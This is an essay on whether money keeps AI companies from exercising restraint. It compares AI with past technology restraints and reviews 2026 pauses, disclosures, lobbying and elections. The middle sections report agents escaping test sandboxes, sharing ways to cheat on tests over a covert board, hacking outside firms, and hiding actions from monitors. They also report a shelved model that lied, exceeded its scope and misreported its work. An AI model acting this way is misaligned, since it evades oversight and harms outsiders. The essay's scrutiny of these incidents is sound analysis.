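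Dugoua searched US patents for 14 possible substitutes and found few mentions before 1987 and a steep rise afterwards. She compared the substitutes with other industrial chemicals to separate the treaty's effect from general trends. She estimates that the treaty raised the number of patents by 135 to 400 per cent, depending on the method. The number climbed gradually after governments signed, whereas companies hiding a finished substitute should have rushed to patent it. In 1987 chemists knew which molecules to try, but industry still had to learn how to make and use them, and the treaty gave companies a reason to do that work.

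CFC sales were about $1 billion a year, so at a profit margin of, say, 10 per cent, all the producers together were giving up $100 million a year. DuPont hoped to gain from the switch to substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe report that it expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, with fewer competitors. Users of CFCs had to pay more, but the chemical was a small part of the price of a refrigerator. DuPont's plan didn't entirely work, because electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions and Congress taxed windfall profits from the remaining CFCs. The company's motives remain disputed, partly because it explained itself differently to different audiences (Smith 1998).

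Compliance was fairly easy to check. There were few large producers, governments reported their figures, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. CFCs can also be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected increase in emissions of one banned CFC. Others later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

The restraint has lasted nearly forty years. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that every country has ratified the treaty and that the ozone layer over Antarctica is expected to recover around 2066. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, mainly because of unusual weather, but The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) cites an estimate that it would have been 1 million to 2 million square miles larger if chemical levels had been the same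 as in 2000. However, the treaty exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as raw materials. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that rising emissions of these chemicals, along with space debris, could delay recovery by up to ten years.

### Cloning and heritable gene editing

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. It had taken them 277 attempts. Many countries soon banned the cloning of human babies, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning by 84 votes to 34. The United States never passed a federal ban. Even so, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child.

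Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting child can pass on. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020) searched worldwide and found relevant policies in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none explicitly permitted it. Grace finds it striking that countries, without any explicit agreement, avoid a technology that might make them more competitive.

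Enforcement depends mainly on medical licences, ethics committees and scientists' fear for their careers. No inspector stopped He Jiankui, and his case became public largely because he wanted recognition for it, so a clinic that kept quiet would be much harder to catch.

There is no reliable estimate of the money forgone by not editing embryos. About half a million babies are born each year through IVF, and if the parents of one in ten paid $20,000 for editing, sellers would take in $1 billion a year. Safe editing for traits such as intelligence might be worth far more, but nobody knows how to do it. Most couples who risk passing on a serious inherited disease can instead have a clinic test their embryos and choose an unaffected one. The restraint has therefore faced little commercial pressure so far.

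That may be changing. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive, an American start-up researching heritable editing, had raised $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The company said it was studying whether the technique could be made safe.

### How AI compares

| | Recombinant DNA | CFCs | Cloning and heritable editing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
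| Size of the prize | Unknown then, tens of billions of dollars later | About $1 billion a year in sales | Perhaps billions a year | Possibly trillions a year |
| Share lost by waiting | Small, since rivals paused | Small, since the treaty bound rivals | Small, since few were trying | Possibly large |
| Substitute | Weakened bacteria and safer experiments | Yes, after years of work | Embryo testing, for most couples | Existing or narrower AI, for some uses |
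| Checking compliance | Fairly easy | Fairly easy | Hard | Mixed |
| Visible harm | None | The ozone hole | Failed pregnancies in cloned animals | Some incidents, but no catastrophe |

AI differs most from these cases in the share of the prize lost by waiting. In the economic models, that share appears to matter more than the size of the prize. Those who waited in all three cases lost little because their rivals waited too, whereas an AI company that waits alone may lose customers within months. Proposals for coordinated pacing are meant to get rival AI companies to wait together.

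More general AI is somewhat like CFCs in 1986 in that it has no proven substitute. A company could keep selling its present models, or build systems for particular tasks such as designing drugs, but nobody has shown that these could provide everything investors hope for from more general AI. It is also unclear which company would take the role DuPont had. A company that could meet strict safety standards more easily than its rivals might profit from them, but this would also increase suspicion that its warnings were self-serving.

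Compliance would be easier to check for AI than for gene editing, because training a frontier model takes large data centres. But Korzekwa warns that a data centre training an AI may be hard to distinguish from one updating a search engine. A more serious problem he raises is that a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone, whereas past technologies mostly did harm in proportion to how much of them people built. The rules on gene editing have worked well, failing to stop only one scientist, He Jiankui, in twenty years, but that record might not be good enough for AI.

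AI has no visible harm comparable to the ozone hole, a measurement that made a global danger hard to dismiss. In this respect it is like recombinant DNA, where scientists paused research because harm was possible. They turned out to have overestimated the danger, and opponents of delaying AI can cite that.

Sceptics can fairly object that none of these technologies offered anyone $3 trillion a year. Geoengineering might be worth that much to the world, but whoever paid for it couldn't charge everyone who benefited. But people usually chose restraint without knowing what they were giving up. Berg writes that very few people at Asilomar foresaw how much would come of recombinant DNA, and Amodei's $3 trillion is also a guess.

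This answer helps only partly, because people act on the gains they expect. In 1974 hardly anyone had invested in gene splicing, whereas AI companies and their investors have already invested huge sums in the expectation of growth. If AI proves less valuable than they hope, they will find out after they have decided whether to wait.

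## What AI companies have done when caution cost money

AI companies repeatedly had to choose between caution and revenue in 2026. The table lists the main decisions in order. "Company's word only" means that the only public evidence is the company's own statement.

| 2026 | Decision | Warning sign | Money at stake | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause if its safeguards are inadequate | No particular one | Its place in the race | Yes, the policy is public |
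| February | Anthropic refuses the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude | Possible use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | Government contracts | Yes, in court |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Its agents had hacked another company | Idle machines, later models | Of the hack, not of the pause |
| August | Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments for several weeks | Its agents had attacked outside companies | Idle machines, later models | Company's word only |
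| September | OpenAI pauses training of its best models for 11 days | A model had reached the internet | Idle machines, later models | Partial |
| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model overstepped its instructions in tests | Sales from an October launch | Company's word, press reports |
| September | OpenAI rules out a stock market listing in 2026 | The summer's incidents | New capital | Yes, it did not list |
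| October | Anthropic tells investors that pacing must be industry-wide | The summer's incidents | Its place in the race | Yes, in its prospectus |
| November | Anthropic puts off its next big training run by at least six weeks | No particular one | A later model | Company's word only |

### A pledge dropped and a contract refused

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. It removed that promise on 24 February 2026. The new policy relies on safety plans and risk reports, and Anthropic does not commit to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

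That exception covers most of the situations in which the pledge would have mattered. A company far ahead of its rivals loses little by waiting, so it hardly needs a promise to make it wait. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead among paid models for long. In Anthropic's defence, it dropped the pledge openly, which is better than officially keeping it and breaking it under pressure.

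Anthropic gave up business in the same month to keep a different limit. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for all lawful purposes, because those would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated it a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Meanwhile, OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon.

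Anthropic has told investors that the dispute may lead customers to delay purchases. Even so, its revenue grew by 145 per cent in the next quarter. The refusal also did not slow the development of its models. A company can keep up with its competitors after turning away a customer, but it may fall behind them if it stops training.

### What the summer's tests missed

In July OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that they got out, set up a covert message board and used it to share ways of cheating on OpenAI's tests. Investigators inside and outside the company agree that it lost control of more than 1,200 agents for weeks. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company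 that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that OpenAI's models hacked four other services, which the article doesn't name. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July.

Anthropic researchers at first took this as proof that their own approach was safer. But in late July the company disclosed that its test agents had also attacked outside companies, including a cybersecurity vendor. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly left the agents connected to the internet, so they hadn't needed to break out. In September Anthropic disclosed another case. Two days later, according to Hindustan Times, a group of AI researchers linked OpenAI's agents to a May cyberattack on a popular software service.

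The companies had missed these warning signs rather than ignored them, but money may still have played a part. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which models used tools. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring, which takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored work. A company in a hurry has an obvious reason to avoid that expense, but nobody has shown that OpenAI left the tests unmonitored to save money.

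### OpenAI's two pauses

Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using online tools in its research systems. It then decided case by case which work could safely resume. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might be capable of the most dangerous kinds of cyberattack.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many ways of doing a task and learns from the ones that earn a reward. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The company wrote that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

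Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued during the pause, Fortune reports, so it was narrower than the headlines suggested. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and launched GPT-6 Astra in early September. It was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main rules on dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Such a rewrite can tighten a company's rules or remove a commitment, as Anthropic's did in February.

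On 20 September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the flaws and cut off internet access. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that other companies use, so the pause also made some outsiders safer.

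The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes the only outside check, a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier that year by METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this. OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier.

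Both pauses were probably cheap. OpenAI doesn't publish its computing costs, but Anthropic's give an idea of the scale. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion on computing for purposes other than serving customers. At that rate, leaving all that capacity idle for 11 days would waste about $400 million. That is less than 1 per cent of the $50 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI reportedly told investors about in October. OpenAI may spend several times as much as Anthropic, but the cost would still be a few per cent of revenue at most.

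Customers might also leave during a pause if rivals have something better. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models are about four months behind the best paid ones. An 11-day delay uses up about a tenth of that lead. A company that paused alone for four months would lose all of it, and no frontier AI company is known to have tried this in 2026.

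### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, expecting it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, but cancelled the launch in late September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), saying the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done.

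OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is the clearest case in 2026 of an AI company giving up a planned launch because of its own test results, before the product had harmed a customer. It counts against the prediction that leaders with trillions at stake will ignore warning signs. It also supports the view that markets reward safety. Few businesses would pay for an assistant that exceeds its authority and misreports what it has done, so OpenAI had a commercial reason for the decision as well as a safety reason.

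The sacrifice was also limited. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models in September, so it had new products to sell. It released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. That was at most seven weeks after the planned launch of 6.1. OpenAI said the new model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Only independent tests could establish whether it also follows its instructions.

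Withdrawing a model after customers have built it into their own work would be a harder decision. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's admission to investors that it may discover some of a model's abilities only after release, and may then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense". Neither company has yet faced that choice with one of its main products.

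### A listing postponed

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told *Fortune* that, given everything happening with safety, this was "an ill-advised moment to go public". In June OpenAI had filed its first papers for a listing. Hindustan Times treats the remark as a dig at Anthropic, which was about to list, and points out that OpenAI had already indicated it would probably not be ready until 2027. Yeni Şafak gives another motive, saying that OpenAI wanted to see how investors received Anthropic.

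The postponement is therefore weak evidence of restraint. It did not delay any model, and OpenAI could still raise money privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It may have made later restraint easier, because OpenAI still has no share price that could fall when it announces a delay. But OpenAI may not stay private for long. Hindustan Times reported that the success of Anthropic's debut had put more pressure on OpenAI to move quickly.

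### What Anthropic told investors about pausing

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially for its own stock market listing. Three days later it published a report, co-written by its co-founder Jack Clark, on AI systems that help to build their successors. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that the report argues for keeping the option to slow down, but that Anthropic would pause only if its leading rivals verifiably did the same.

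The company repeated this condition to investors in its October prospectus. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic will give outside evaluators access whatever its rivals do, but will carry out the rest of Amodei's plan for pacing only if the whole industry joins in. He also concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, which its own researchers find the most alarming development, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

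A shortage of cash can't explain why Anthropic won't pause alone. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and had to pay $69.8 billion for purchases and leases within the next 12 months. Its listing and the accompanying private sale raised another $107.3 billion, not counting the extra shares the banks bought later. Anthropic could pay those bills more than three times over without earning a dollar, although it would still have to pay its staff and the larger bills in later years. For the next year at least, its reason for not pausing alone must be fear of losing its place to rivals.

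Anthropic has nonetheless delayed some work. In a post on 31 August it said it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings where models practise tasks, for several weeks. It still released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, in September. In late November Amodei said the company had put off training its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

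The six-week pause is longer than either of OpenAI's training pauses and about a third of the lead over free models. It goes further than the prospectus would suggest. But no outsider has reported checking it, and customers will notice only if the model arrives late. A company can also use six weeks to finish preparations it would have needed anyway.

### Sales, customers and share prices

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 145 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, and it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments during this period, but there are better explanations for the figures. Mowshowitz blames the quality of the product. Users disliked several versions of Claude, one of the newer models had problems with data retention, and OpenAI's Astra impressed people.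 Prices were also falling. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 per cent in September.

Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI, which had announced the most prominent pause. If short pauses drove customers away, OpenAI should have been the one to struggle. It is too early to rule out a later effect, though, because pausing training delays products that would have gone on sale months later.

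Commentators disagree about how much a longer slowdown would cost. The Hindustan Times says it would barely affect Anthropic's revenue, since the company's models are already more than intelligent enough for most business customers. But Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter before the prospectus came from models less than six months old, which suggests that customers switch to new models as soon as they can.

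Both claims can be true if customers switch because something better is available, not because the old model has stopped being useful. Customers could go elsewhere if Anthropic waited alone, but if every company waited, most would have nothing better to switch to and would probably keep paying. This difference between waiting alone and waiting together also matters in the economic models, and it gives Anthropic a commercial reason to support an industry-wide slowdown. Anthropic might gain from one if the makers of cheaper free models also had to slow down. Those models handled more than half the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August, up from 13 per cent in April, although nearly two-thirds of the spending there still went to Anthropic.

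Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported that the September pledges, with their talk of slowing down, had unsettled some of the start-ups that buy from both companies. A start-up that has planned its product around next year's model has good reason to be nervous, but the reported unease falls far short of showing that many customers left.

Neither company had listed shares in September, so estimates of Anthropic's value have to serve as a rough substitute for a share price. They stood at about $2 trillion when Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and The Tech Portal reports that people were still discussing that figure in early October. The figure had dropped to $1.5 trillion by the time Anthropic set its offer price in November. Yeni Şafak dates the start of the decline to mid-August and links it to slower growth and cheaper rivals. By either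 account, the call to slow down seems to have mattered less than ordinary business news.

Demand for Anthropic's shares was strong at the IPO. The company had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 and sold 980 million at $83. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, notes that the first-day gain came while US share indexes were at seven-month lows. The shares later rose sharply when the six-week delay was announced, though other good news arrived the same day.

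Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital is a large investor in Anthropic, had predicted in September that the listing would go ahead because "the market knows how to price risk". The market can price the risk of a lawsuit or a lost customer, but the risk of human extinction gives shareholders no reason to sell, and limited liability shields them from most of the cost of a smaller catastrophe. A high share price therefore doesn't show that investors think the technology is safe.

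### Warnings that the law requires

US law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe the main risks to its business in a prospectus, and investors can sue if it leaves out something important. The website The State of AI argues that Anthropic's earlier warnings about extinction had cost it very little and helped to set it apart from its rivals, whereas it makes the statements in its prospectus under threat of liability.

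The same law gives a company a selfish reason to be frank. John Coffee, a securities law expert at Columbia University, told Hindustan Times that once the regulator has approved Anthropic's disclosures, they limit its liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. They would not protect it from lawsuits by people its products had harmed, although cigarette companies did use the warnings on their packets as a defense against smokers who sued.

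Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risks in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing of just over 250 pages. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. It warned that because its models write much of its code and do part of its safety research, a model with unintended aims could sabotage both. It said that the models are getting better at hiding such aims and that its ability to detect them "may decline as a result". It also said that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the losses from a catastrophe.

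Nolan calls these "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company about to go public. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, says long lists of risks are common. But David Hsu of the Wharton School says "this is not an ordinary technology risk", because the company is asking investors to fund more autonomous AI while admitting that the AI's abilities could outpace safety.

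Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot". He complains that it mentions extinction only briefly and treats controlling AI as a mostly routine problem, because it wants to claim a grand mission while sounding like a normal company. He also thinks it understates how much it would pay for safety. If he is right, Anthropic made itself look both less dangerous and less cautious than it is, as one would expect from a company courting investors.

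The prospectus is unusually frank for a prospectus, but mild compared with what people at Anthropic have said elsewhere. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at the company, wrote in September that he thought the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was more than 10 per cent. The prospectus's warning that AI "could" pose existential risks would be true whether the chance was 25 per cent or one in a million. Investors can't tell from it how worried the company's leaders are, and the law doesn't require them to give a number.

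### What insiders say

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, warning that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Semafor, *How do you price the end of the world?*, 2026). He had joined earlier in the year because of the company's reputation for safety. The State of AI reports that he told the *Wall Street Journal* the safety work there is sincere but hard to protect while competitors are advancing. His complaint is mainly about competition. It offers little support for the claim that greedy leaders hide warning signs, although he may not have seen everything in less than a year there.

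In the same week Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. The offer is hypothetical, since nobody can sell him that chance. But he and Hubinger took a financial risk by speaking out while their employer was preparing to sell shares, because they could have frightened investors. This counts against the idea that owning shares keeps employees quiet, at least for these two. Anthropic had grown to more than 5,000 employees by November, and most of them have said nothing in public. They may be less worried, more discreet or more attached to their shares.

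OpenAI's staff have doubts as well, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former colleague. He says in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) that he has given talks to current employees since leaving, and that people at the AI companies keep asking themselves, "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?" Staff who ask this openly are not in the shared denial that Bénabou's model describes. They may be closer to the people in Grace's examples, who see the danger and carry on because they would lose a lot by stopping and change little.

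Some former allies now judge Anthropic more harshly. In the week of the listing, an open letter accused the company of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good". On the day of the listing, more than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Former employees told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its cautious culture as it grew. Anthropic replied that it wants to start a "race to the top" by showing that a careful company can succeed commercially. These critics know the field well, but most have no access to the company's internal test results.

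Private writing is often better evidence of motive than public statements, and Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a charity into a business brought some of it to light. In 2017, while considering how OpenAI might break away from Musk, co-founder Greg Brockman, now its president, asked himself in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" OpenAI says that Musk's lawyers took such passages out of context, and that Musk had himself demanded majority ownership. The entry shows that at least one founder was thinking about a personal fortune when he considered how to organise the company. It isn't evidence that he would ignore a warning sign, because OpenAI had no dangerous product in 2017.

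### When nobody is watching

OpenAI's August pause followed a break-in that the victim had already made public, and its September pause came while the press and the government were watching it closely. Another public failure could have hurt OpenAI far more than losing a few weeks of training, so a company that cared only about money might also have paused.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause costs a company $400 million and reduces the chance of another break-in from 20 to 10 per cent. If a break-in would cost the company $10 billion in lost customers, the pause saves it $1 billion on average, so it pauses. But if only one break-in in five becomes public, and the company loses customers only when that happens, the pause saves it just $200 million on average. The company then carries on, although the danger to outsiders is the same.

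The best evidence of restraint would be a company's response to a warning that it could have kept to itself. GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest case, since the warning signs appeared in internal tests. But OpenAI cancelled the launch during its September pause, when a misbehaving new model would have been especially embarrassing, so nobody can tell whether it would have done the same a year earlier.

Quiet restraint is also hard to see, so companies may be more careful than the public record suggests. Anthropic says it had an early version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and held it back partly for fear of setting off a race. No public incident had forced the decision, and ChatGPT's success suggests it was expensive. But Anthropic was then a small research company with no listed shares and no huge computing bills. Outsiders know about the decision mainly because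 Anthropic later chose to talk about it.

The May cyberattack may be an example of the opposite. If the researchers who traced it to OpenAI's agents are right, the agents had behaved similarly two months before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI announced no pause in May. It may have missed the attack, as it initially missed the one in July, or it may have known and said nothing. An investigator would need the company's internal records from May to find out which.

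## Money and the politics of AI rules

A law that made every AI company wait at the same time would remove much of their fear of losing to rivals, but Amodei argues that the money in AI makes even simple measures hard to pass. Public filings show much of what AI companies and investors have spent on politics. Two measures Amodei supported, limits on chip exports to China and state disclosure laws, help show what that money achieved.

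### Lobbying

Between July and September 2026, the chip designer Nvidia spent $2.15 million on lobbying the federal government, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI spent $1.53 million. Each figure was a company record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). A watchdog group put the total at $7.5 million, which is higher than the sum of these figures because the companies use different accounting methods. Nvidia's spending had grown the fastest, from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025.

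These are small sums for such companies. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* reports that Anthropic's came to about 0.01 per cent of its revenue for the quarter, and that Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter. Total spending on AI lobbying is much larger. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for six technology companies in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

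Lobbying doesn't have to succeed often to be worth the money. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from sales to China in the three months to October 2026. At that pace, annual sales would be $9.6 billion. If half of that were profit, Nvidia could recover $6 million in lobbying costs by raising its chance of keeping those sales by an eighth of a percentage point.

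But companies also lobby for rules. Anthropic lobbied on a bill to restrict chip exports, and it has long wanted such restrictions. OpenAI lobbied for antitrust protection for competitors that share information, which companies might need if they agreed to slow down together. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) that the companies want government support as much as they want to deter regulation. So a rise in lobbying is weak evidence that money is blocking restraint.

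### The November elections

AI money played a larger part in the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, wants a single light-touch federal law in place of differing state rules, while a rival network, Public First, wants stricter rules. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

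| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Backers include | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Dario Amodei and other advocates of AI safety |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given money on condition that the group doesn't spend it on elections. Such a gift can still free other donors' money for campaigns.

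The network that wanted stricter rules spent more, but the industry's side had other money too. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in all, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* reports that Meta was spending another $65 million through super PACs in state politics.

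Leading the Future's record of wins looks better than it was, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge found that the two networks put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Money could make a difference in competitive races, but White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that candidates backed by the AI and cryptocurrency industries had lost nine of the first twelve called. Cryptocurrency groups supplied most of that money, so these losses are weaker evidence about the effect of AI money.

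The best-known election contest over AI was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act. Public First spent $15 million to support him, but he lost. Most of the two networks' spending therefore favored Bores, although his defeat is often attributed to technology money. OpenAI employees objected so strongly to the campaign against him that Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million.

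In November, groups tied to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, but she lost. The network also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then backed state AI rules. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help.

Voters had turned against AI by then. In an exit poll, two-thirds said it would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money. But AI was only one reason Democrats won both chambers. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses midterm elections, and that voters were angry about the cost of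 living and the war in Iran.

An industry that loses an election can still block a law. If a bill has to pass four stages, such as a committee, the House, the Senate and the president, and has a 70 per cent chance at each, its overall chance is 24 per cent. A supporter who makes one stage certain raises that to 34 per cent, but an opponent who blocks one stage kills the bill. Leading the Future's spokesman made a similar point after the election, saying that no AI law could pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

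The same hurdles have frustrated the industry, which needs Congress to pass a law to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* reports that AI companies have so far failed to persuade Congress to stop states from regulating AI.

### Chip exports to China

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In 2025 Jim Banks, a Republican senator, proposed the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority in buying such chips. The bill had support in both parties, and Microsoft, a large buyer of chips, backed it. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with help from the White House, and negotiators removed it from that year's defence bill. Banks has since told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the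 company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the Gain AI Act.

Weeks later the Trump administration let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its best, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. This episode fits Amodei's argument well, because one company did much to defeat the Gain AI Act, a modest measure that would have left Nvidia free to sell whatever Americans didn't buy.

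In January 2026 a House committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block export licences for advanced chips. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed it. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill* attributes the failure of earlier efforts partly to the White House's alliance with Nvidia and other technology companies.

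A scandal changed this in November. Huang admitted to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials were investigating over the diversion of Nvidia chips to China. US intelligence reportedly suspected her of being a spy. Beijing called the allegations unfounded, Huang said he had never believed she was one, and Megaspeed says it follows the law. Democrats had also just won Congress. By early December the leaders of both chambers had agreed to put three bills into the annual defence package:

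| Bill | What it would do | Changes and objections |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months | The White House added limits on Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad | An industry group had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible |
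| Match Act | Press allies to stop selling chip-making machines to China | Makers may still service restricted machines if they get US permission |

The package had not yet become law, but Congress has passed such a package every year for half a century. In the same week, Nvidia announced that it would require many of its overseas cloud customers to use software that can track the location of its chips. The announcement casts doubt on the industry's claim that tracking might not be feasible.

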